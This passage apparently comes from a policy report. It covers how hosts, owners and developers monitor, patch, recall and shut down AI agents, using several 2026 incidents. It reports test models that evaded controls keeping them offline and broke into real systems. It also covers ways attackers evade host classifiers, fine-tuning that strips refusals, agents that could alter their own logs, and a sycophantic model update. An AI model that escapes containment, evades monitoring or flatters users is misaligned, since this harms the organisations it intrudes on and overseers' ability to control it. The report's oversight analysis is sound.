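Finally, the cloud company that owns the machines can measure how heavily they are being used. That could reveal a customer who suddenly starts running thousands of agents, but it won't reveal one bad payment. The company could also read unprotected data on its machines, which confidential computing is designed to prevent.

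Banks and websites see the same kinds of request under all five arrangements. The table shows who can watch from the other four places.

| Arrangement | Prompts and outputs | Actions in the agent software | Network traffic | Load on the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | Provider | Provider | Provider; the user's network carries only the link to the provider | Provider, or the cloud company it rents from |
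| Split agent | Host and user | User | User's internet provider or employer | Host or its cloud company, for the model |
| Open model from a hosting company | Host and usually the user | Usually the user | Usually the user's internet provider or employer | Host or its cloud company |
| On-site closed model | Customer | Customer | Customer, and its internet provider if the agent goes online | Customer |
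| Self-run agent | User | User | User's internet provider or employer | User |

A developer that publishes its weights can't watch from any of these places unless it also hosts the model. Moonshot can monitor people who rent Kimi K3.1 Pro from it, but not those who rent the same model from another company. That company decides how closely to watch, and a customer who dislikes its checks can find another host.

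Owners who run open models do have one advantage, which is that they can read all of the model's written reasoning. Many models write out this reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI withholds its models' full reasoning from customers, partly to prevent distillation, so someone whose split agent uses one of these models can check what the agent did but can't read everything the model wrote beforehand.

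### How hosts look for misuse

A host can start by checking who its customers are, for example by asking for a phone number and a payment card, or for proof of identity before giving access to its riskiest models. Determined people can get around these checks. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) reports that the banned accounts had used VPNs, which hide a user's location. Unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, after a chain of security breaches at other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026).

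Hosts also use classifiers, automated filters that score prompts and replies for signs of misuse. A classifier can check far more text than people could, but when misuse is rare, most of its alarms are false:

Share of alarms that are real = (misuse rate × detection rate) ÷ (misuse rate × detection rate + (1 − misuse rate) × false alarm rate)

Suppose a host handles 10 million tasks a day, and 100 of them are attacks. Its classifier detects 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tasks. The classifier raises about 10,095 alarms a day, of which only 95 are real. If the host blocked every flagged task, it would refuse about 10,000 legitimate tasks a day.

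The host can have a slower, more accurate model reread the flagged tasks. If that model dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the attacks, about 186 cases remain, almost half of them attacks. A small team can review that many by hand and decide which accounts to warn or ban.

Some misuse shows up only when a host compares many accounts. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which someone could use for distillation. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that the campaign involved more than 15,000 accounts. Spread across 15,000 accounts, 1.5 million requests a month would average only 100 per account, fewer than many ordinary customers make. A host can still connect the accounts if they send similar prompts, share payment details or become active at the same times.

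Working out who controls the accounts is harder. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were behind part of the campaign but offered no hard evidence. Detection also took time. The earliest activity OpenAI found dated from the first week of July, according to the company's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

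### What threat reports can and can't tell us

OpenAI regularly publishes reports on people it has caught misusing its models. In June 2026, its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned for covertly trying to influence American debates about technology. One group produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices.

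An investigation that starts with a few accounts can uncover much more. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described how an inquiry into AI-written social media posts led to a supposed think tank, whose website contained copied academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign appears to have reached relatively few people.

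In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian one ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was original work by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. OpenAI could see the operators' requests to ChatGPT, but it had to investigate the rest of the operation from outside.

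These reports include only the cases the host caught. Nobody publishes similar reports on self-run agents, because no one can watch them all. Readers therefore can't tell from OpenAI's case count whether people misuse hosted agents more or less often than self-run ones.

### What a host can miss

Under a zero-data-retention contract, as with confidential computing, a host can check a prompt as it arrives but can't go back to it later. It's also much harder for the host to compare requests across weeks or accounts. Customers with these contracts are often businesses that the host knows well, which reduces the risk, but someone could still steal an employee's access.

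An attacker can also divide a task into parts that look harmless. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group broke the work into small technical requests and claimed to be testing a client's security. Anthropic could eventually piece the campaign together because the requests all went to one host.

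If the attacker spreads the parts of a task among several hosts, none of them sees the whole task. An attacker can also give the difficult but harmless parts to a closed model and use a self-run model for the parts that a host would refuse. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tests this method and reports that combining a strong, well-guarded model with a weaker, less guarded one produced vulnerable code and manipulative tweets much more often than using either alone. Hosts could share information about suspicious requests to catch this, but that would reduce their customers' privacy, and they still couldn't see the self-run part.

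When access is resold, the host can't tell who the customers are. A reseller opens accounts with the host, often under false names, and passes on requests from people who could not or would not sign up themselves. Several customers' requests can come through one account, so the same user may seem to be writing marketing copy and attacking a hospital. The host can ban the account, but at most the reseller knows who the attacker is. Legitimate intermediaries cause a milder version of this problem, as Anthropic found with Claude Gov.

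### When developers missed their own models

Developers see the most when they test their own models, because they control the model, the agent software and usually the machines. In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got around controls designed to keep them off the internet. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into systems at Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models.

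OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an OpenAI team had noticed early signs in late May. But the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious those signs were. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, and its investigators connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI already had a system that monitored models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems, but it improved its monitoring techniques after studying the incident, so the version it had in July might have done worse. It now requires this monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing.

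The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the test machines connected. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found all three incidents in late July. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) points out that the two developers' incidents were not equally serious.

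Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported an incident after an exercise with seven models and 122 runs. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers to find out what the models could do without them.

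OpenAI and Anthropic had also switched off safeguards they use with the public, so these incidents don't measure how well hosts monitor paying customers. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked what its models did. But the incidents weaken the argument that a large company running an agent keeps it under control, because both companies had the records and Anthropic left its records unexamined for months.

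### What the owner of a self-run agent can see

Only the owner of a self-run agent can see its prompts or actions. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to keep detailed records of everything they do, which could make them easier to check than human workers. It also warns that agents work too fast, and on too large a scale, for traditional monitoring.

Pham and colleagues' coding agent made about 30 calls in ten minutes. At that pace, an agent would make 1,440 calls in an eight-hour day, and an owner who spent 30 seconds checking each one would need 12 hours. The owner could instead check a sample, set alerts for payments and deleted files, or have another model read the log. Running that model on the agent's graphics card would slow the agent down, and renting one would mean sending the log to a host.

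The log also has to be trustworthy. An agent that can write to its log's folder could delete or overwrite entries, either by mistake or by following a hidden instruction, and a hacker who took over the machine could do the same. A careful owner keeps a copy on another device that the agent can't reach. In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to limit what their agents can access and to monitor their activity, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). A company with a security team can follow that advice more easily than a household can.

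Logs don't help if the owner is the one causing harm. A court could order the owner to hand them over, but only after someone had traced the agent to its owner, and by then the owner might have deleted them. The machine's power use doesn't reveal much either, since an electricity company couldn't tell whether a graphics card was running an agent or a game.

This leaves the people and companies that the agent deals with, some of whom are good at noticing trouble. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a Claude model published a harmful software package on a public registry, and the registry's automatic checks removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had run it. But when Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that its models had entered, neither had noticed the intrusion.

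### Agents that identify themselves

Websites and banks could do more if they knew which requests came from agents and who was responsible for them. Chan and colleagues proposed three ways to find out in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024):

- **Agent identifiers** tell the other party that it is dealing with an AI agent, and may tell it which one.
- **Real-time monitoring** checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone can respond quickly.
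- **Activity logs** record what the agent did, which helps investigators find harm that appears later or involves several agents.

Each measure can reveal more or less information. An identifier might show only that an AI agent sent a request, or it might also name the model, the developer and the user. Chan and colleagues also consider agents that no central provider runs, and suggest that companies supplying hardware or software services for these agents might have to help carry out the measures. They warn that the measures could harm privacy and concentrate power.

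A later paper by Chan and other colleagues, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), examines the shared systems that agents would need. It proposes binding an agent to the identity of a person or company that is legally responsible for it. Other proposals include certificates that describe how an agent behaves, a way to report incidents and a way to undo an agent's actions. Binding an identity could suit self-run agents well, because a bank could vouch that a known customer is responsible for the bookkeeper's agent without seeing its prompts or knowing which model it runs.

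*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments should support standards for identifiers that show which developer is accountable. Knowing the developer would be of limited use for agents that users run themselves. An identifier would let a shop trace a Qwen agent to Alibaba, but Alibaba doesn't know who downloaded the weights or what they did with them.

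### Signing an agent's requests

The simplest identifier on the web is the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or other program gives its name. It proves nothing, because anyone can write any name there. A website can also check whether a request comes from an internet address that the provider has published, which is harder to fake. A digital signature gives stronger proof:

1. The provider creates a pair of linked numbers called keys. It publishes one and keeps the other secret.
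2. Before the agent's request leaves the provider's machines, software uses the secret key to add a signature based on the contents of the request.
3. The website checks the signature with the published key. If someone has changed the signed parts or used a different secret key, the check fails.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests in this way. Seven published stable user-agent strings and internet addresses that websites could check. Six made their traffic look like that of a person using the Chrome browser. Payment companies have also begun to use signatures. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets shops check that Visa has approved a shopping agent.

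A valid signature shows that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not who the user is or whether the request is legitimate. The bookkeeper's €900 payment to a criminal could have carried a valid signature. The main benefit of a signature is that the bank would know which provider to ask for the log.

Identifying an agent can also work against its user, because a website that recognises an agent can block it. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI search company Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant" and should have the same access as the person who sent it. As long as websites treat known agents worse than people, agents that pass for people will have an advantage.

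Websites could reverse this by giving signed agents better access and challenging all other automated traffic. But then a self-run agent would need someone to vouch for it. If only large providers could issue accepted signatures, people would have another reason to rent. Identity checks by banks or governments would remove that reason, but the owner could still leave the signature off whenever the agent did something dishonest.

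### What developers disclose

People who rent an agent often can't see much of its work either. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of their actions and reasoning, while six gave only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve either didn't let users monitor their usage or only told them when they reached a limit. For 21 agents, the researchers found no sign that the agent told people by default that it was an AI.

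Developers disclosed even less about safety. Of the 240 entries on safety in the index, 135 were blank. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, while the agents from Moonshot and the start-up Manus had information in just one. The researchers found evidence of outside testing for three agents.

A blank entry in the index means Staufer and colleagues found no public information, so a developer may do more than the index shows. They relied on documents and did not test how the agents behaved. They asked every developer for corrections, but only four replied in any detail. The index predates Muse and Dots.

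Responsibility for monitoring is often divided. HubSpot, a business software company, lets its customers build agents on its platform using OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will do with these agents, and the customers can't inspect the model. Each company sees something the others don't, so a fault can go unnoticed even though between them they have all the evidence.

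Almost all of the 30 agents used models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a few hosts could monitor most of the popular agents if they chose to. That makes misuse easier to find, but it also gives those hosts the wide view of people's lives that worries supporters of self-run agents.

### Do attackers rent or own?

Host monitoring does not stop every attacker from using hosted models. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), quoted in Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), three NCSC experts attribute much of the fall in attackers' costs to agent software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which other programs use a hosted model, so these resellers sell access to models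 that a host is supposed to be monitoring.

The change was recent. As recently as late September, Martin wrote that nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of security patches. Most of the software attackers now use was written for security professionals, who test an organisation's defences by attacking them with permission. Artex, the program that has received the most attention, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

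The NCSC doesn't say how many attackers use each kind of model. Some pay resellers, which suggests that closed models are still worth the trouble or that resold access is convenient. Open models are also useful for this work. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5 was competitive with leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting weaknesses.

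Better monitoring by hosts would therefore help, but only partly. If hosts shut down every reseller, some attackers would lose access to the best models and have to use weaker open ones. That would give defenders a little more time, but it would also push the remaining attacks onto machines where no host could see them.

For now, the organisations under attack can often see activity that the host can't. The NCSC says the attackers' agents are "noisy" and easy to detect because they try so many things so quickly. It also says ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Both points apply whether the attacker rents a model or owns one. But the NCSC warns that future attack software may be designed for stealth, and then victims would learn much less from their own records.

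## Who can patch or recall a faulty agent?

A patch corrects a fault in a model or its software, and a recall withdraws a model or product version from everyone who uses it. A host can do either for all its customers at once. A patch or recall takes effect on a self-run agent only if its owner acts on it, though owners can also refuse a change that would make their agents worse.

### One change for every customer

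A host can patch a rented model in three places. The quickest to change is the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each user's text, which the host can rewrite within hours. The host can also add or retrain a classifier to block requests the model should not answer. Changing the weights usually takes longest, because the host has to train and test a new version unless it can restore an old one.

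If the host also runs the agent software, it can change the software too, for example by making every agent ask before it deletes a file. With a split agent, the host's patch covers only the model. A bookkeeper who rents a model for OpenClaw gets the patched model automatically but still has to update OpenClaw.

Some patches depend on stored conversations. Anthropic requires customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can study new ways around the model's safeguards. The company admits that this policy hurts its dealings with customers.

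### Five days in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. An agent with this fault could do more damage than a chatbot, for example by paying a questionable invoice because its user seemed hurried.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. The episode lasted about five days, and users did not have to install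 anything.

The fault had reached users just as easily. OpenAI had combined several changes that looked good individually, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and its other tests looked good, so it released the update. It didn't announce the change in advance because it expected few people to notice.

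A host can limit such mistakes by giving an update to a small group first. OpenAI did this, but the trial didn't reveal the fault because the users in it liked the new model. A gradual release catches only the faults that show up in what the host measures. OpenAI has since said that it will hold back a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when its metrics look good.

### OpenClaw's owners had to update it themselves

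In January 2026, researchers reported a serious fault in OpenClaw. If the owner clicked a link made by an attacker, the attacker could steal the token that controls the agent and take over the computer. According to the security company Admin By Request, OpenClaw's developers published a corrected version on 29 January, less than 24 hours after receiving the report. They fixed a related fault just as quickly in February.

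The developers were faster than OpenAI had been, but their patch protected only the people who installed it. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) scanned the internet five days later and found more than 17,500 vulnerable installations of OpenClaw and its variants. Another scan, by the company SecurityScorecard, found exposed control panels at 28,663 addresses in 76 countries. Techzine reports that attackers could have taken over 12,812 of those installations, or about 45%.

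*ASTELD* (August 2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 installations reachable from the internet, of which over 15,000 could be taken over by known methods. On those figures, the vulnerable share had fallen to about 3%, but the number of vulnerable machines had not fallen. The trend is uncertain because the scans used different methods. Part of the drop in the vulnerable share may also come from new users, who start with a corrected version.

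Owners had to keep up with about six new security advisories, which are public notices of faults, each day. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 between 31 January and 15 April, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 by 15 May. An owner who updated once a month would have had roughly 170 published faults waiting by the end of the month, though one new version can fix many faults and some faults would not have affected that owner's setup. The number is high partly because so many people were examining the code. A closed program could have as many faults that its users never hear about.

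Automatic updates would remove most of the delay. But an owner who accepts them gives the software's developers much of the power that a host has, and a bad update would then spread as quickly as OpenAI's did. A criminal who stole the developers' credentials could spread a malicious update just as quickly. The software and the model are separate layers, so an owner can compromise by letting the software install security fixes automatically while keeping the same weights.

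### Published weights stay as they are

Weights are harder to patch than software. A developer that finds a fault in a published model can release a corrected version, but it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that a fault in one popular open model can cause failures in many products at once, and that a fix helps only the products whose developers adopt it. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models.

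Modified versions, such as the more than 150,000 built on Qwen, make the problem worse. Each started from a particular release of Qwen, so a later correction to Qwen doesn't fix it. The makers would have to repeat their modifications on the corrected model, test the results and persuade users to download them. Many of the makers have probably moved on to other projects. Researchers have tried putting hidden marks in models to make copies traceable, but the marks are harder to preserve when anyone can edit the weights.

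Owners can also undo a developer's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a fairly small amount of further training can remove that refusal. One skilled person can then publish the altered model for others to download. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so a bookkeeper who trains a model on old letters might do this without noticing.

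Developers can hold back a model's weights while they look for faults. Z.AI had selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened it to more people through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Until then, Z.AI could patch the model as any host can. Moonshot had a similar but short opportunity with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it rented out for 12 days before publication.

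### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers find it very hard to remove what a model has already learned, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains. They can instead try to stop the model from learning it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons, using a public set of exam questions as a harmless substitute for the most dangerous knowledge.

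Their method had three steps:

1. They used a language model to draw up a list of key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in, which was true of about 92% of the main training data.
2. In the strictest version, they removed all the other documents. In a milder version, a second model read some of them and put back those that were harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.
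3. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter.

The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by training them for 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly broke one of the added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

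Filtering is less useful for agents, because an agent can look things up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it. Combining the filter with a later safeguard helped, but nothing they tried withstood further training combined with supplied text.

The experiment was also small. The models were weaker than other open models of their size, and O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. An attacker might have more trouble finding good training material than paying for computing power. The experiment's dataset and questions cost more than $200,000 to create.

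Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found much less resistance from filtering alone. They trained models with up to about a billion weights and used medicine as the forbidden subject. Their largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one. They then added regular weight adjustments during training to make the model worse at predicting the removed text. This raised the requirement about 20-fold, to 2.1 million tokens, which is still only around 0.01% of the original training tokens. They measured how well a model predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, which may explain part of the difference.

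Filtering may work better in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, and found that the effect grew with model size up to 1.8 billion weights, which is still far smaller than the leading open models. Some developers already filter the data they train on, leaving many viruses out of the data for the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

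Even if filtering works at full scale, it only removes knowledge. It would make an open model less useful to someone planning an attack, but it would not correct faulty behavior, such as an agent emptying a folder when its user asks it to tidy up.

### What owners gain

Owners don't get a host's quick patches, but they also avoid its bad updates. Someone running a downloaded model in April 2025 could have kept working, unaffected by the bad GPT-4o update. An owner who does install a bad update can undo it in the time it takes to load the old files.

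Owners also don't have to switch models when a host retires one. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models, three months for specialised ones and as little as two weeks for previews. Six months is enough for most customers to switch, but they have to retest their agents each time.

Finally, owners can repair faults that a developer would never get round to. If a self-run agent keeps confusing day and month on invoices from American suppliers, the owner can fine-tune the model or, more simply, have the agent software convert the dates before the model reads them. Tse and colleagues add that security teams can adapt open models to their own defences without depending on a few providers.

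Most households couldn't repair a faulty agent themselves, and anyone who keeps an old model also keeps its faults. The ability to repair an agent is most useful to organisations with engineers. Others benefit mainly if they use a popular model and can download someone else's repair.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The clearest example of an AI recall began with an order from the American government. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

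Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. Their report reached the government. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known time the United States had used export controls this way.

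Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it would obey but called the fault narrow and the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

Customers had used Fable for three days and received no notice. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so a customer whose agent relied on Fable could switch to one of those, rent from another company or wait. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations, but foreign partners were still excluded. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations regained access, including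 federal agencies.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's letter, which said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Subscribers on most paid plans could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July and then had to buy credits. Customers who rented it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got a promise to restore it as quickly as possible, but no date.

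Fable also came back with a patch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Every customer got this side effect along with the fix, including those with no interest in cybersecurity.

The episode shows that a host can recall a model completely. After one letter, Anthropic cut off every customer on the same day, and after another it restored their access. But the recall was badly targeted. The order was about foreigners, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic could turn the models off for everyone more easily than it could separate the two groups.

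The recall may not have removed much danger either. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same weaknesses. All of the models it tested could write the same demonstration code, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a company that publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, the government withdrew an ability that was still available in models it couldn't recall.

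The order also gave customers in other countries a reason to avoid renting from American companies. Fortune (2026) suggested that some might turn to domestic models, and noted China has good ones while Europe has "no real answer". A European company could protect itself by downloading a Chinese model.

### Could anyone recall an open model?

The June order could not have withdrawn weights that people had already downloaded, but sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says removal is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, who no longer know where to find the model. More determined people can still get it if someone has saved a copy or uploaded it elsewhere. Removal also has no effect on agents already running.

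A government could achieve more by ordering hosting companies to stop offering the model. Most use of open models is probably on rented machines, so an order could end much of the model's use within a day. An American order would bind Fireworks AI and Together AI, but not a host in China. Customers of the American companies could also download the weights before the order took effect and run the model themselves, if they had the hardware.

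If hosts withdrew a faulty model that needs a whole server, it would lose most of its users, because few people can run one that large themselves. But people would keep running a model at home if it were small enough to fit on a graphics card.

| Arrangement | Who patches the model? | Who patches the agent software? | Who can recall the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | Provider | Provider | Provider, for everyone at once |
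| Split agent | Host | User | Host, for everyone at once |
| Open model from a hosting company | Host | Usually the user | Each host for its own customers, who can go elsewhere |
| On-site closed model | Developer, if the customer installs the update | User or developer, depending on the contract | Developer, as far as the contract and licence allow |
| Self-run agent | User | User | Nobody; a developer can only ask |

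### What car recalls suggest

Car makers have long experience with recalls, yet owners in the United States typically get only around 65 to 75% of recalled cars repaired. The repair is free, and the manufacturer can write to almost every owner because the authorities keep a register of cars. Millions of cars with Takata airbags stayed unrepaired for years, even though the airbags had killed people.

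Remote updates do much better, reaching nearly every car that can receive a repair over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection. In December 2023, Tesla used one to recall about 2 million cars because of a problem with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. But a high completion rate doesn't prove that the repair works. In April 2024, after some of the updated cars had crashed, American regulators began to investigate whether the new software had solved the problem.

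These rates allow a rough estimate of how many self-run agents a recall could repair:

Share repaired = share of owners who hear of it × share of those who act × share whose version the repair fits

The table applies this to 100,000 agents with the same fault. It assumes that 70% of the owners who hear about a repair install it, as with cars. Nobody keeps a register of people who download a model, so the table also assumes that only half of them hear about the repair. The 50% figure and the shares for automatic updates and modified models are guesses.

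| How the repair arrives | Assumptions | Agents repaired |
|---|---|---|
| The host changes a rented model | None | 100,000 |
| Automatic update | 80% of owners leave updates on, and 99% of those updates succeed | 79,200 |
| Public notice | 50% hear, and 70% of them act | 35,000 |
| Public notice, with many modified models | The same, but the repair doesn't fit 40% of the agents | 21,000 |

Automatic updates affect this estimate more than anything else. They are realistic for agent software, which is small and changes often. They suit model weights less well, since a new model can be many gigabytes and may behave differently in ways the owner has not tested.

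Even the lower figures could be too high for a model withdrawal, because a car owner gets the car back in better condition, while someone who deletes a faulty model loses a working tool. The developer could give owners a reason to switch by releasing a better model at the same time, but people exploiting the fault would keep the old one.

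## Who can shut down an agent that is running?

A provider can halt a hosted agent within seconds of noticing a problem. Only the owner can directly halt a self-run agent, although banks, shops and server companies can block much of what it does. A repair can take weeks to reach every owner, which is too slow when an agent is already doing damage.

### One agent, one user or every copy

Stopping one agent ends a single job and leaves the user's other agents running. Stopping all of one user's agents makes sense when someone has stolen the user's password or the user is committing fraud. Stopping every copy of a model deals with faults in the model itself, but affects everyone who relies on that model.

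Businesses can already buy the narrower kinds of switch. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike introduced a switch that lets a business quickly cut off access to AI models.

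A developer can stop every copy of a closed model within hours, but it can't stop copies of open weights that people have downloaded. In June, Anthropic received a government letter about Claude Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic also needed other hosts to cut off access. Amazon told its cloud customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

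### Six switches

A working agent depends on several things, and each gives someone a way to stop it:

- The process is the running agent software. Ending it prevents new actions, but programs that run all night often restart by themselves after a crash.
- The model endpoint is the address to which the software sends its calls. An agent that calls its model 30 times in ten minutes would stall within about 20 seconds if the host stopped answering.
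- Credentials let the agent into email, shops and other services. Changing a password may leave existing sessions open, so the user often has to sign out every device as well.
- The payment account pays for what the agent buys. Freezing a card blocks new purchases but doesn't cancel earlier ones.
- The network connection carries everything the agent does online. Unplugging a home router stops an agent at home from shopping, but has no effect on one in a data centre.
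- The rented server may hold the software, the model or both. The company that owns it can turn it off, whatever is running on it.

Cutting off the model may not stop everything the agent has started. If the agent has already written and started a script that places orders, the script can keep running without the model.

### Thirty-six wrong orders

Suppose the owner of a small hotel asks an agent to keep the kitchen stocked. At 1 a.m., the supplier's website accepts a €60 order but doesn't show a confirmation. The agent treats the order as failed and tries again every ten minutes. When the owner wakes at 7 a.m., the agent has placed 36 orders totaling €2,160. Ganglani (2026), in *AI Agent Kill Switch Spend Limits [2026 Guide]*, identifies retries and loops like this as a main reason agents can waste money faster than people.

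If the agent is hosted, the provider can see the repeated orders and pause the agent automatically. Pausing it after three identical orders would limit the loss to €180. The owner's other agents could keep working, but the supplier would still deliver the three orders unless someone cancelled them. A provider that doesn't look for repeated purchases might not notice them.

The company hosting a split agent's model could also notice the pattern, but it can only stop answering the agent's calls. If it suspended the owner's account, the agent would stall at its next call, as would everything else that uses the account. The agent's software would keep running, and it could switch to another company's model if the owner had set one up as a backup.

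This switch is weaker when the agent uses an open model from a hosting company. A service such as OpenRouter can send a request to another host if the first one fails, so the agent might lose only a few seconds.

A large hotel chain might install a closed model on its own site, though a single hotel would not. The developer then couldn't see the orders. The chain's IT staff could end the process within minutes if someone was on duty at 1 a.m.

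If the hotel's owner runs the whole agent on a computer in the back office, only the supplier and the card company are likely to notice before morning. The card company could limit the loss to €300 by refusing the sixth identical charge, but the agent would still be running and might try a different card or supplier.

| Arrangement | Who could notice overnight | First switch and its speed | What could carry on | Next switch |
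|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | Provider, card company, supplier | Provider pauses the agent, seconds after an alert | Deliveries already ordered | Card company blocks the card, if the provider misses the fault |
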